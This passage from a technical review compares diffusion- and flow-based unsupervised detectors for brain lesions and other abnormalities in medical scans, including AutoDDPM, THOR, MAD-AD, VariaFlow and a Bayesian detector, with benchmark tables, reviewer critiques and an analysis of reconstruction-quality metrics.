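| Patched diffusion | Simplex | 22.28 | 8.02 | 30.16 | 47.66 |
| THOR | Simplex | 29.74 | 11.54 | 39.20 | 63.64 |

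THOR did best with both kinds of noise, except that AutoDDPM was slightly ahead on large lesions. AutoDDPM scored almost six points lower overall than in its own paper, on nearly the same test slices. One difference is that the models were now trained on lesion-free ATLAS slices instead of FastMRI+ scans.

In the same paper, Bercea and colleagues tested the detectors on children's wrist X-rays, where THOR found more abnormalities but often raised more false alarms. Its recall for fractures was 75%, compared with 46% for AutoDDPM, but their F1 scores, which combine recall and precision as Dice does, were nearly the same (16.5% and 15.8%). For periosteal reactions, where new bone forms on the surface of an injured one, THOR had higher recall than AutoDDPM (76% compared with 62%) but a lower F1 (16.6% compared with 29.0%). THOR's F1 was lower for four of the six kinds of abnormality. Bercea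 and colleagues attribute some of the false alarms to plaster casts and displaced bones, which differ from a healthy wrist but are not labeled.

### MAD-AD replaces patches of a compressed scan

AutoDDPM and THOR both begin by adding noise to the whole scan, so healthy tissue is already damaged when they make the first mask. *MAD-AD* (Beizaee, Lodygensky and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step. It uses a pretrained autoencoder to compress each 256×256-pixel slice into a 32×32 grid, so each cell corresponds to roughly 8×8 pixels.

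In training, the program adds noise to random patches covering up to 40% of a healthy grid, and the network learns to restore the clean grid and mark the noisy cells. At test time, the program compresses the patient's scan into a grid and treats any lesion as noise already present. In each of ten steps, the network marks suspicious cells, and the program moves only those towards the predicted healthy values. The decoder turns the corrected grid into an image, and the residual gives the anomaly map.

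This works only if a compressed lesion looks enough like random noise for the network to mark it. Training does not guarantee this, but the results suggest that it often happens. On ATLAS, the best-case Dice was 51.6% for all strokes, compared with 29.7% for THOR. The lead was smaller within each size group: 15.5% against 11.5% on small lesions, 50.1% against 39.2% on medium ones and 64.1% against 63.6% on large ones. The THOR figures come from the THOR paper, which used smaller images, so the conditions were not identical. Beizaee and colleagues suspect that compression makes their detector overlook very small lesions.

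On BraTS tumours, averaged over four contrasts, MAD-AD scored 70.3%, plain diffusion 41.1% and AutoDDPM 38.9%, so selective replacement did not help AutoDDPM there. MAD-AD still scored 63.6% when Beizaee and colleagues used only its predicted masks as the anomaly map. Most of its detection therefore comes from marking the suspicious cells, and the rest comes from subtracting the corrected image.

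### Why the result depends on the mask

If p is the tissue that the model paints inside the mask, the final reconstruction and its residual are approximately

x̂ = (1 − M)·x + M·p

r = |x − x̂| = M·|x − p|

Outside the mask, M and the residual are both 0, however abnormal the tissue, so the detector cannot find any part of a lesion there. If the mask covers a share q of the lesion, the highest possible Dice score is 2q/(1 + q), or 67% when the mask covers half. If the first reconstruction copies a lesion, the mask can omit it, and later steps cannot recover it. Faint lesions are at particular risk. If the first reconstruction changes a lesion by 0.05 and a healthy fold by 0.15, a mask threshold of 0.10 selects the fold for replacement and preserves the lesion.

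Inside the mask, the residual at a healthy pixel is the content drift. A hypothetical slice with 5,000 brain pixels and a 50-pixel lesion illustrates the trade-off. In this example, the model correctly replaces all lesion tissue inside the mask, and 10% of the healthy pixels there drift enough to cause a false alarm.

| Mask | Lesion pixels inside | Healthy pixels inside | False alarms | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
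| Whole brain | 50 | 4,950 | 495 | 17% |
| Generous | 50 | 950 | 95 | 51% |
| Narrow | 25 | 80 | 8 | 60% |

The generous mask is much better than redrawing the whole brain, but it still produces almost two false alarms for every lesion pixel. The narrow mask has the best Dice score even though it misses half the lesion, so tuning for Dice can favour a mask that misses lesion tissue. Real masks may do worse than the example, because the healthy pixels they include are those that the first pass reconstructed badly.

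AutoDDPM's second pass can correct only some of these errors. At t = 50, the noise is weak and the first reconstruction keeps 99% of its weight, so a misplaced fold or a remnant of a large lesion can easily survive. Re-sampling adds some new structure in Bercea and colleagues' example images, but they did not measure how often it repairs such errors.

THOR and MAD-AD update their masks, so they depend less on a single early decision. But once THOR has put a lesion back into the image, its next estimate starts with the lesion in place. MAD-AD leaves unchanged any cell that its network never marks. According to Beizaee and colleagues, THOR may miss a subtle lesion because it differs too little from the reconstruction to stay replaced, and may raise a false alarm when healthy tissue has lost its detail to noise and differs too much for THOR to restore it.

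### How strict should a mask be?

Rescaling the anomaly map within each scan may also cause the program to replace tissue in a healthy brain. If the largest difference is 0.05 in a healthy person and 0.50 in a patient, both become 1 after rescaling. In *CADD*, Lawry Aguila, Ijishakin and colleagues (2025) suggest this as a reason for THOR's errors on healthy scans. Their detector, CADD, marks a region only if its anomaly score is in the top 5% for that scan and above the 95th percentile for healthy people at that position.

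The CADD paper compared its method with three-dimensional versions of AutoDDPM and THOR that work on compressed scans. On healthy people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, the average reconstruction error was 0.033 for plain diffusion, 0.022 for AutoDDPM, 0.011 for THOR and 0.010 for CADD. Keeping most of the original scan clearly reduced content drift.

Detection improved less. On scans from a Tokyo hospital, the AUROC for telling patients with tumours or strokes from healthy people was 0.58 for plain diffusion, 0.63 for THOR, 0.74 for AutoDDPM and 0.76 for CADD. A variational autoencoder reached 0.81 despite its blurry reconstructions. Lawry Aguila and colleagues think that CADD's mask, which protects healthy brains, may be too strict to replace large lesions completely, so much of a large lesion can remain in the reconstruction.

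### What reviewers questioned and later tests found

The conference that accepted THOR, by Bercea and colleagues, published its reviews with the paper. One reviewer noticed an example in which THOR and plain diffusion had identical reconstructions but very different anomaly maps. That difference must have come from the scoring, not from putting healthy tissue back into the image. The reviewer asked for tests without LPIPS, without widening the masks and without averaging over steps, and also objected that the study had no validation set and trained on slices from the test dataset.

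The researchers replied that no patient appeared in both training and test data, and that they had included ATLAS slices in the training data to reduce domain shift. They attributed most of the improvement to the intermediate masks but left the requested tests for future work. The reviewer still recommended a weak rejection, citing the missing tests, the lack of a validation set, the ATLAS training slices and the use of only one slice per scan. Without those tests, the published scores show that the whole THOR pipeline worked better on these slices, but not how much of the gain came from preserving healthy tissue.

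Roy and colleagues also included AutoDDPM and THOR in their comparison of Gaussian and simplex noise. The table gives the best-case Dice in percent.

| Scans | Plain, Gaussian | AutoDDPM, Gaussian | Plain, simplex | THOR, simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large tumours, FLAIR | 36.7 | 44.7 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| Medium tumours, FLAIR | 31.8 | 45.2 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| Simulated Alzheimer's, PET | 25.2 | 9.8 | 40.9 | 43.0 |

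AutoDDPM improved on plain diffusion for tumours, but THOR made little difference to the simplex model. AutoDDPM's low PET score is consistent with a weakness of masks, which can easily miss a large region that is only slightly dim. But the plain model's Dice score of 25.2% may not reflect real detection. Its AUPRC was 14.1%, which random scores would also give if lesions covered about 14% of the pixels. In that case, flagging every pixel would give a Dice score of about 25%.

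In *AREPAS*, Mitic, Seeböck and colleagues (2025) tested the detectors on CT scans of 25 patients with mild COVID-19, using thresholds chosen on 25 others. THOR flagged 90% of the diseased pixels, but only 4.5% of everything it flagged was disease. AutoDDPM flagged 31% of the diseased pixels, 13% of everything it flagged was disease, and it failed to rebuild the fine blood vessels. Both THOR (8.7%) and AutoDDPM (17.4%) had lower Dice scores than AnoDDPM (22.9%), which does not use a mask.

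Small lesions remain difficult for all three mask-based detectors. *OpenMAP-HIE* retrained them for scans of 44 newborns with brain injury, half of whom had lesions covering less than 1% of the brain. The best-case Dice was 8.5% for AutoDDPM, 16.2% for THOR and 16.6% for MAD-AD.

*VariaFlow* compared AutoDDPM and THOR with its own detector, which scores each residual against the spread of several possible healthy reconstructions. All the models were trained on the same healthy T1 slices from IXI and ATLAS and tested on strokes in ATLAS and tumours in BraTS and UCSF-PDGM. The table gives sensitivity (recall) and precision, in percent, at the threshold with the best Dice score on the test data.

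| Detector | ATLAS: sensitivity | ATLAS: precision | UCSF-PDGM: sensitivity | UCSF-PDGM: precision | BraTS: sensitivity | BraTS: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDDPM | 27.0 | 9.3 | 51.6 | 22.3 | 52.7 | 20.6 |
| THOR | 24.7 | 19.4 | 44.4 | 23.3 | 48.3 | 21.4 |
| VariaFlow | 58.9 | 51.3 | 52.1 | 38.3 | 53.0 | 37.1 |

AutoDDPM and THOR each missed about three quarters of the lesion pixels on strokes. For every lesion pixel they found, AutoDDPM also flagged about ten healthy pixels and THOR about four. On small strokes, the best-case Dice score was 3.3% for AutoDDPM and 6.7% for THOR, compared with 18.9% for VariaFlow.

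BraTS gives the most direct comparison of false alarms, because AutoDDPM and VariaFlow found almost the same share of the tumour pixels. For each tumour pixel found, AutoDDPM flagged 3.9 healthy pixels and VariaFlow flagged 1.7. Poor handling of the older detectors probably doesn't explain the difference, since the tests used their official code and Bercea is an author of all three papers. Some of the flagged tissue may be abnormal but unlabelled, such as a ventricle that has expanded beside an old stroke. But the tests scored all three detectors against the same incomplete outlines, so missing labels probably don't explain the whole difference.

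## VariaFlow and Bayesian detectors: allowing for many possible healthy images

Noise and masks remove information from a scan, and many healthy brains would fit what is left. A reconstruction shows only one of them, which may not match the patient's anatomy. Healthy tissue can therefore leave a residual even if the model works perfectly. VariaFlow, which outperformed AutoDDPM and THOR in the tests on strokes and tumours, makes several reconstructions and takes their differences into account.

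### One draw from many

Suppose noise has hidden a fold of the cortex, and the rest of the scan would fit a fold in either of two positions. A model that denoises step by step produces a fold in one of them. If it is the wrong one, the residual is large both where the patient's fold is and where the model put one. More training would not help, because the noised scan no longer shows where the fold was. A model that predicts the clean image in one step produces a faint fold in both positions, because its squared-error loss is lowest for the average of all the images that fit. This leaves some error at both positions.

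For a single pixel, let σ be the standard deviation of its brightness across all the healthy images that fit the noised scan. If the patient is healthy and the model has learned the right distribution, the patient's scan is simply one more draw from the same set. The average squared residual is then:

- 2σ² when the detector compares the scan with one reconstruction
- σ²·(1 + 1/N) when it compares the scan with the average of N reconstructions

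Averaging many reconstructions halves the squared error at best.

But several reconstructions also provide an estimate of σ, and the detector can divide each residual by it. Suppose a healthy fold has a residual of 0.30 where the reconstructions have a spread of 0.25, and a faint lesion has a residual of 0.15 in uniform tissue where the spread is 0.03. The plain residual ranks the fold first. Dividing by the spread reverses the order:

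0.30 / 0.25 = 1.2 for the fold

0.15 / 0.03 = 5 for the lesion

In the simulated-lesion experiments, a lesion stood out only if it changed the brightness by more than the error on healthy tissue. With the new score, a faint lesion can stand out despite larger errors elsewhere, if healthy tissue varies little where the lesion is.

### Ten reconstructions and how their pixels vary together

Behrendt, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Mahalanobis Distance to enhance Unsupervised Brain MRI Anomaly Detection*, had already tried this with cDDPM, the detector that receives extra information about brightness. They noised each scan ten times to level 500, with fresh noise each time, and reconstructed all ten versions. They then measured how far the scan x lay from the average reconstruction μ:

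distance = sqrt((x − μ)ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(x − μ))

This is the Mahalanobis distance, where the covariance matrix Σ describes how the reconstructions vary. In a simple version, Σ contains only each pixel's variance, which amounts to dividing each residual by the spread. The full version also includes how pixels vary together. Both versions multiply the result by an ordinary anomaly map. The table gives the best-case Dice in percent.

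| Score | Tumours (BraTS, T2) | Strokes (ATLAS, T1) | Multiple sclerosis (MSLUB, T2) | White matter spots (WMH, T1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reconstruction | 54.4 | 19.9 | 11.6 | 16.0 |
| Average of ten | 58.5 | 21.1 | 11.8 | 17.1 |
| Ten, variance of each pixel | 58.5 | 20.3 | 12.3 | 16.8 |
| Ten, full covariance | 64.7 | 26.7 | 15.4 | 16.7 |

Dividing by each pixel's spread did no better than averaging. Behrendt and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions varied more at the edges of lesions, so the division lowered the score there. Another likely reason is that cDDPM reconstructs in one step, which makes each reconstruction close to an average. The spread between reconstructions therefore understates how much healthy anatomy varies.

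The full covariance matrix helped on three of the four datasets. When a fold moves, many pixels change together, and the matrix records this pattern. Ten reconstructions can vary around their average in at most nine independent patterns. The distance largely ignores differences that follow these patterns and gives full weight to all other differences.

### How VariaFlow makes and scores its reconstructions

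VariaFlow, published in October 2026, hides tissue with masks and fills the gaps using *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion that needs fewer steps. In training, the program mixes a healthy image x with an image of pure noise z:

x_s = (1 − s)·z + s·x

As s goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from noise to image, in the constant direction x − z. The network v_θ learns to predict this direction from x_s and s. To generate an image, the program starts from noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the predicted direction:

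x_(s+Δs) = x_s + Δs·v_θ(x_s, s)

VariaFlow takes eight steps, compared with 350 for THOR.

At test time, the program covers the 128×128 slice with overlapping square windows, 49 with sides of 32 pixels and nine with sides of 64. It blanks out one window at a time, and the model fills it with healthy tissue that matches the surrounding scan. The program then blends the filled windows of each size into a full reconstruction. It runs this whole process five times for each window size, starting from different noise each time.

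At each pixel, the residual R is the difference between the scan and the median of the five reconstructions, and σ is their standard deviation. The program combines the two window sizes by taking the geometric mean of their residuals and of their variances. The final score is

S = R / (σ + γ)

where γ is 0.025. This constant prevents extreme scores where the reconstructions happen to agree almost exactly, but it also weakens the correction. In the earlier example, the fold would score 1.1 and the lesion 2.7. *VariaFlow* reports choosing γ for the highest AUPRC in initial experiments, which requires labelled lesions.

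The geometric mean suppresses errors that appear at only one window size. For example, residuals of 0.30 and 0.02 combine to 0.08. It could also lower the score of a large lesion, because if the lesion extends beyond a small window, the model can continue the visible part into the gap, as it can in patched diffusion.

### Do reconstructions agree on lesions?

Dividing by the spread works only if the reconstructions agree on the healthy tissue that should replace a lesion. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2024) assume the opposite in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble Uncertainty for Enhanced Medical Anomaly Detection*. They train several autoencoders, expecting them to agree on healthy tissue but disagree on anomalies, which none of them has seen. Disagreement is then a sign of disease, and dividing by it would hide lesions.

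Their results only partly support this assumption. When plain autoencoders scored images by disagreement instead of reconstruction error, the AUROC for telling diseased from healthy images rose from 0.669 to 0.694 on one set of chest X-rays but fell from 0.797 to 0.598 on brain MRI. Gu and colleagues raised the MRI figure to 0.892 by training the networks to use different internal features and adding a second measure of disagreement.

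The two assumptions apply to different kinds of model. An autoencoder receives the lesion as input, and each network may respond to it differently. If the lesion fits inside a window, VariaFlow masks it, so every reconstruction should contain similar healthy tissue there.

### VariaFlow's results

REFLECT, the strongest of the other detectors compared, also uses flow matching, but it works on compressed scans and is trained to correct synthetic anomalies. Dice scores are best-case percentages, and small lesions are those that cover fewer than 71 pixels.

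| Test images | Detector | AUROC | AUPRC | Dice, all | Dice, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS strokes | REFLECT | 0.938 | 0.581 | 55.9 | 9.4 |
| ATLAS strokes | VariaFlow | 0.942 | 0.526 | 54.9 | 18.9 |
| UCSF-PDGM tumours | REFLECT | 0.724 | 0.308 | 35.2 | 0.7 |
| UCSF-PDGM tumours | VariaFlow | 0.795 | 0.422 | 44.2 | 2.4 |
| BraTS tumours | REFLECT | 0.683 | 0.278 | 33.2 | 0.6 |
| BraTS tumours | VariaFlow | 0.780 | 0.416 | 43.7 | 2.6 |

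On strokes, where some of the training scans came from the same dataset, REFLECT was slightly better overall. When each detector's threshold was set so that it found half of the lesion pixels, 61% of the pixels REFLECT flagged were lesion, compared with 57% for VariaFlow. VariaFlow scored twice as high as REFLECT on small strokes, and it did better on every measure in the table for tumours from datasets that neither detector had trained on. Its scores for small tumours were the best in the comparison, but so low that it practically failed on them.

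An ablation on the stroke slices separates the effects of the median and the spread:

| Score | AUPRC | Best-case Dice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reconstruction | about 0.35 | about 40 |
| Median of five, plain residual | 0.401 | 43.9 |
| Two reconstructions, divided by spread | about 0.51 | about 54 |
| Five reconstructions, divided by spread | 0.526 | 54.9 |

Taking the median of five reconstructions raised the AUPRC by about 0.05, and dividing by the spread added another 0.125. This is good evidence that using the spread reduces false alarms, but the spread accounts for less than half of VariaFlow's lead over the mask-based detectors. Even with one reconstruction, VariaFlow's AUPRC was about 0.35, compared with 0.14 for THOR and 0.09 for AutoDDPM. The rest of the lead must come from other parts of the design, such as filling small windows from intact surroundings.

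Two reconstructions gave most of the benefit, but two can agree by chance and leave a false alarm in place. Increasing the number from five to ten doubled the running time with negligible gain.

The paper gives two AUROC values for the same final score on the stroke slices, 0.942 in the main comparison and 0.837 in the ablation, although the AUPRC and Dice scores are the same in both. If the lower figure is correct, REFLECT had a higher AUROC than VariaFlow on strokes, and dividing by the spread reduced VariaFlow's AUROC from 0.857 to 0.837.

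VariaFlow takes 17.8 seconds to make five reconstructions of one slice on a data-centre graphics processor, whereas REFLECT needs 0.12 seconds. At 17.8 seconds per slice, VariaFlow would take about half an hour to process 100 slices. The tests used only one slice per patient.

### Where dividing by the spread fails

*VariaFlow* describes two patients on whom the detector did badly. In the first, a ventricle had expanded into the space left by an old stroke, and the ventricle's high anomaly score overshadowed the stroke beside it. The expansion is a real effect of the disease, but the experts had outlined only the stroke, so the flagged ventricle lowered the Dice score. In the second, the detector missed a subtle lesion that resembled cortical folds, and it flagged an imaging artefact at the base of the skull.

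Dividing by the spread lowers every score in regions where healthy brains vary, including the scores of lesions, and this weakness may be hard to avoid. The missed lesion, with a residual of 0.30 among folds where the spread is 0.25, scores 1.2, the same as the healthy fold in the earlier example.

The spread also reflects only the variation the model learned from its training scans. If a new scanner makes grey matter brighter, the residual can grow without the spread growing. VariaFlow's AUPRC was about a fifth lower on the two tumour datasets than on ATLAS, while REFLECT's was about half as high. VariaFlow was therefore less sensitive to the change, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the scanner from that of the disease.

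### Inferring the lesion and the healthy image together

In September 2026, Roy and colleagues introduced a detector that estimates the healthy image and the lesion mask at the same time. They treat detection as an inverse problem, which means working back from a measurement to whatever produced it, as in sharpening a blurred photograph. We usually know how a photograph was blurred, but no formula describes how disease changes a healthy brain into the patient's scan. The detector therefore uses a simple approximation in which, at each pixel, the scan y equals the healthy image x plus a random error with standard deviation r/m.

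Here r is the error expected in healthy tissue, and the mask m lies between 0 and 1. Unlike in AutoDDPM's mask, a value near 1 means healthy and a value near 0 means abnormal. The scan and the healthy image should agree to within about r if m is 1, but can easily differ by ten times as much if m is 0.1.

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each combination of healthy image and mask for a given scan:

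p(x, m | y) ∝ p(y | x, m)·p(x)·p(m)

The first factor is the approximation just described. The second comes from a diffusion model trained on healthy images, and the third favours smooth masks, in which neighbouring pixels have similar values.

Leaving p(m) aside, the most probable mask value at a pixel with difference d = y − x is the one that minimises

m²·d² / (2r²) − log m

The first term rewards a low m where the difference is large. The second penalises a low m, which keeps the program from marking the whole brain as abnormal. The minimum is at m = r/|d|, or as close to 1 as possible if the difference is smaller than r. For example, a difference of four times r gives a mask value of 0.25. The mask value again compares the residual with an expected error, but r is the same across the image, while VariaFlow's σ varies from pixel to pixel.

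The mask in turn affects the healthy image. For a given m, the most probable brightness is a weighted average of the diffusion model's prediction x̂ and the scan:

x = (x̂ + m²·y) / (1 + m²)

If a lesion pixel has a brightness of 0.80 and the model predicts 0.45, its brightness in the healthy image is 0.63 when the mask value m is 1 but 0.45 when m is 0.1. Lowering m brings the healthy image closer to the prediction, which increases the difference from the scan and lowers m further.

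The program works through 150 noise levels. At each one, it takes 75 small, partly random steps towards more probable combinations of image and mask, then adds fresh noise to the image. The repeated noise makes it easier to correct early errors, whereas AutoDDPM keeps the mask from its first pass unchanged. The final mask is the anomaly map, so the detector needs no separate residual.

Roy and colleagues trained one model on healthy FLAIR slices and another on healthy PET scans. The table gives the best-case Dice in percent. IterMask2 learns from synthetic anomalies.

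| Detector | Large tumours, FLAIR | Medium tumours, FLAIR | Simulated Alzheimer's, PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian detector | 72.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| Best other diffusion detector | 63.1 | 51.5 | 43.0 |
| IterMask2 | 78.7 | 71.0 | 40.1 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 68.6 | 66.9 | 47.3 |
| Variational autoencoder | 56.3 | 48.3 | 61.9 |

The Bayesian detector clearly beat the other diffusion detectors on all three tasks, and none of its rivals did well on both tumours and PET. But IterMask2 did better on both groups of tumours, as did the denoising autoencoder on medium ones. On PET, the variational autoencoder came within four points of the Bayesian detector while processing 535 slices per second rather than 2.8. The PET result is also based on simulated disease in 50 scans.

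In an ablation on large tumours, removing the mask made the model reproduce the diseased image, an extreme case of lesion copying, and the Dice score was zero. Removing only the preference for smooth masks lowered the score from 72.3% to 46.6%. Smooth masks suit large, connected lesions but might erase small ones. The study did not test this because it left out the third of slices with the smallest lesions.

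### Relying less on the residual

Combining all of a scan's residuals into one score mixes lesions with harmless errors. *Reconstruction-Shift Discrimination via Mask-Guided Latent Diffusion for Medical Anomaly Detection* (Wan, Cai and colleagues, August 2026) replaces that score with a classifier. The program masks part of a compressed healthy image, and a diffusion model restores it. The classifier learns to tell the original images from the restored ones. At test time, the anomaly score is the probability that the classifier assigns to the patient's scan being "restored". The method still uses a residual to map where the lesion lies.

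The AUROC for telling diseased from healthy images was 0.872 on brain tumours (best competing score 0.861), 0.938 on breast ultrasound (0.899) and 0.843 on chest X-rays (0.813). On brain tumours, replacing the classifier with a combined residual lowered image-level average precision from 0.943 to 0.897.

The classifier also affects how the diffusion model learns, because training favours restorations that the classifier can recognise. When Wan and colleagues blocked this influence, the Dice score for locating tumours fell from 0.763 to 0.717, about the same as with no classifier. They set the thresholds for these scores on healthy images, as a clinic could. However, the classifier works only if tumours differ from healthy scans in ways similar to restored images. Wan and colleagues say they have yet to study more broadly how well this carries over to unfamiliar diseases and scanners.

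*Single-Step Reconstruction-Free Anomaly Detection and Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Moradi, Grasso and colleagues, 2025) presents RADAR, which detects anomalies without reconstructing the image. RADAR adds only one step of noise, which barely changes the image, and examines the network's prediction of that noise. The prediction should resemble random noise on normal images, but on defects it forms visible patterns that an edge filter picks out. This avoids having to choose a noise level and damaging healthy detail.

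Moradi and colleagues tested RADAR on photographs of 3D-printed material and tiles, not on medical scans. Its F1 score for detecting defective images was 0.85 on the printed material and 0.67 on tiles, while the next best method scored 0.72 and 0.60. On tiles, RADAR found 51% of the defective images, while two reconstruction-based diffusion detectors found 57%. The photographs show repetitive or random textures, so these results are weak evidence of how RADAR would perform on brain scans, where normal tissue looks different at every position.

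*OpenMAP-HIE* applies a similar idea to newborns with brain injury. It compares two predictions of the noise, one from a model of healthy newborns and one from a version that also receives the patient's scan. Its average Dice score was 28.3%, the highest of the unsupervised detectors compared. But this injury slows the movement of water in the tissue, and the detector keeps only differences in that direction, so it is no longer a detector for unknown diseases. Adding a map that compares each patient's values with those of a reference population raised the score to 60.2%. This map also accounts for normal variation, but between real people rather than between reconstructions.

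### When the lesion disappears before detection

All these detectors depend on the scan showing the lesion. An MRI scanner measures spatial frequencies line by line, and a computer turns them into an image. Recording fewer lines shortens the scan, and a generative model can fill in what is missing. If the model was trained mainly on healthy images, it may weaken or remove a lesion, even when the measurements contain evidence of it. A detector that compares the altered image with a healthy reference then finds little difference.

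Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues analyse this with a simple model in *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly* (November 2026). For one component of the image, such as a single spatial frequency, let q be its variance among healthy people divided by the variance of the measurement noise. An estimate that combines the measurement with a prior for healthy images keeps a share q/(1 + q) of any departure from the healthy average. It keeps 90% of a lesion's contribution to that component when q = 9, but only half when q = 1.

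The filled-in images can also cause false alarms. Some methods generate several possible images but force all of them to match the same noisy measurements. The images then vary too little, given the noise. A test that divides by their spread therefore flags small deviations in healthy tissue as significant, which can undo the benefit of variance-adjusted scoring.

Tricard and colleagues propose *selective anchoring*. The program identifies the components that the scanner measured reliably, keeps their measured values, and uses the generative model to fill in only the rest. When it tests for lesions, it adds the known measurement noise to the spread.

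They tested eight generative methods on FLAIR scans from 60 tumour patients, simulating scans that recorded 64 of 256 lines. To obtain a healthy reference, they blanked out alternating squares and filled them with healthy tissue. The table gives percentages averaged over the eight methods.

| Measure | Without anchoring | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 78.4 | 84.6 |
| Sensitivity at thresholds set on healthy scans | 20.2 | 44.1 |
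| False alarms at the same thresholds | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Lesion sensitivity at one false mark per four slices | 38.8 | 47.5 |
| Same, tumours of 11–23 mm | 6.9 | 10.1 |
| Same, tumours of 45 mm or more | 71.9 | 79.3 |

Anchoring more than doubled sensitivity at fixed thresholds with almost no increase in false alarms, although nine out of ten of the smallest tumours still went undetected. In these MRI tests, most of the benefit probably came from correcting the spread rather than restoring lost lesions. Even without anchoring, the methods preserved 89% to 93% of the tumours' contrast, and anchoring added only about one percentage point. But for the reliably measured components, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 68% of the time without anchoring, compared with 90% with it.

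Lesion removal was more serious in CT. In simulated low-dose scans, two of the methods preserved only 61–62% of the contrast of artificial lesions, and anchoring raised this to 78–79%. Lesion removal was also worse in noisier MRI. At eight times the usual noise, the four methods tested preserved only 72–84% of the tumours' contrast.

Tricard and colleagues simulated all the measurements and assumed that the noise level was known. In one CT test, underestimating the noise by 20% raised the false alarm rate to between 13% and 18%, compared with a target of 5%. The healthy reference was also a major source of error. In the MRI tests, when they built it using the true image and the tumour outlines, the AUROC was nearly perfect even without anchoring. The incomplete measurements therefore contained enough evidence to detect most tumours, and much of the difficulty lay in estimating what the patient's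 brain would look like without a tumour.

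## Radiologists' ratings and scores for the reconstructed images

Dice scores and AUPRC measure the quality of the anomaly map, not of the pseudo-healthy image used to compute it. Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025) evaluated both in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*. They scored the reconstructions of 14 detectors with three new measures, counted the abnormalities each detector found, and had 16 radiologists rate images from five detectors. They argue that researchers who look only at anomaly maps tend to fit a detector to one kind of lesion, such as bright spots or large tumours. A model that has properly learned healthy anatomy should also find diseases that its developers did not anticipate.

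### What the three measures reward

The *Restoration Quality Index* (RQI) tests how well a model reproduces scans of healthy people who were not in its training data. It uses LPIPS, the measure of perceptual difference that also helps AutoDDPM choose which tissue to replace:

RQI = average over healthy scans of [1 − LPIPS(x, x̂) / 25]

Identical images have an LPIPS of 0, which gives an RQI of 1. Bercea and colleagues chose 25 as the upper limit because the worst detector, a variational autoencoder, stayed below it.

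The *Anomaly to Healthy Index* (AHI) tests whether the reconstructions of patients' scans look like scans of healthy people. It relies on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two collections of images. A pretrained network extracts features from every image, and the FID measures how much the two collections differ in the average and spread of those features. Let F_R be the distance from the reconstructions to the healthy training scans, F_P the distance from the patients' original scans to the same training scans, and F_U the distance from scans of other healthy people. Then

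AHI = 1 − (F_R − F_U) / (F_P − F_U)

with results limited to the range from 0 to 1. If F_U is 40, F_P is 100 and F_R is 70, the reconstructions have closed half the gap and the AHI is 0.5. If blur puts the reconstructions even further from healthy scans than the diseased originals were, the AHI is 0. Many of the 14 detectors scored close to 0.

The *Healthy Conservation and Anomaly Correction Index* (CACI) compares each patient's scan with its reconstruction, using experts' lesion outlines. If S_H is the structural similarity (SSIM) in healthy tissue and S_L the similarity inside the lesion, then

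CACI = 2 / (1/S_H + 1/(S_H − S_L))

The CACI is the harmonic mean of S_H and S_H − S_L, with negative differences set to 0. A detector scores well if it leaves healthy tissue unchanged and changes the lesion. For example, if S_H = 0.9 and S_L = 0.5, the CACI is 0.55.

If an autoencoder returned every scan unchanged, LPIPS would be 0 and the RQI would be a perfect 1. The AHI would be 0 because the reconstructions would be exactly as far from healthy scans as the originals. The CACI would also be 0 because the lesion would be as well preserved as the healthy tissue. The ordinary autoencoder in the study came close to this pattern, with a high RQI and a low AHI and CACI. Variational autoencoders removed more of the lesions, but their blurred images had a poor RQI.

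Bercea and colleagues therefore combine the three:

combined score = ½ · [2·RQI·CACI / (RQI + CACI) + AHI]

The copying autoencoder gets 0.

CACI rewards any change to the lesion, including a wrong one. Correctly restored healthy tissue usually still has some similarity to the lesion, so even a perfect repair would score only 0.67 if S_H = 1 and S_L = 0.5. A model that filled the lesion with meaningless patterns could reduce S_L to 0 and score 1.

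### Finding 159 of 171 abnormalities

Bercea and colleagues trained the detectors on T1 slices from 581 IXI volunteers and 131 healthy people in FastMRI+, a collection of clinical scans. They kept 15 more healthy FastMRI+ scans for validation and 30 for testing. They used one slice from the middle of each brain. They also tested on the 420 ATLAS stroke slices from the AutoDDPM paper and 171 FastMRI+ abnormalities that an expert had marked with boxes.

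The 171 abnormalities fall into 13 categories of very uneven size. According to the supplement by Bercea and colleagues, 69 of the abnormalities are traces of treatment: 44 post-treatment changes, 15 openings in the skull and 10 places where surgeons had removed tissue. Three categories have only one case each.

The table gives the results for eight of the detectors. RA, the reversed autoencoder, is trained to generate realistic healthy images. PHANES, like AutoDDPM, masks suspicious tissue and replaces it.

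| Detector | Found (of 171) | Average F1 (%) | Best-case Dice, all strokes (%) | Small strokes | Large strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 25 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 13.2 |
| Variational autoencoder | 90 | 11.6 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 20.5 |
| AnoDDPM, Gaussian noise | 114 | 14.6 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 23.2 |
| AnoDDPM, simplex noise | 133 | 23.1 | 17.8 | 3.5 | 52.3 |
| RA | 142 | 39.7 | 14.5 | 2.8 | 42.3 |
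| Patched diffusion | 153 | 27.6 | 17.0 | 3.7 | 43.7 |
| PHANES | 157 | 39.1 | 21.8 | 5.5 | 54.4 |
| AutoDDPM | 159 | 41.5 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 37.8 |

The autoencoder missed all 26 masses and all 18 cases of oedema (swelling), as expected of a model that copies its input. AutoDDPM found all 26 masses and 16 of the oedema cases. PHANES was better on enlarged ventricles, finding all 19 with an F1 of 80.5%, while AutoDDPM found 18 with an F1 of 40.8%.

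The AutoDDPM and THOR papers report different Dice scores for AutoDDPM on largely the same stroke slices, so a difference of a few points between detectors is weak evidence that one is better.

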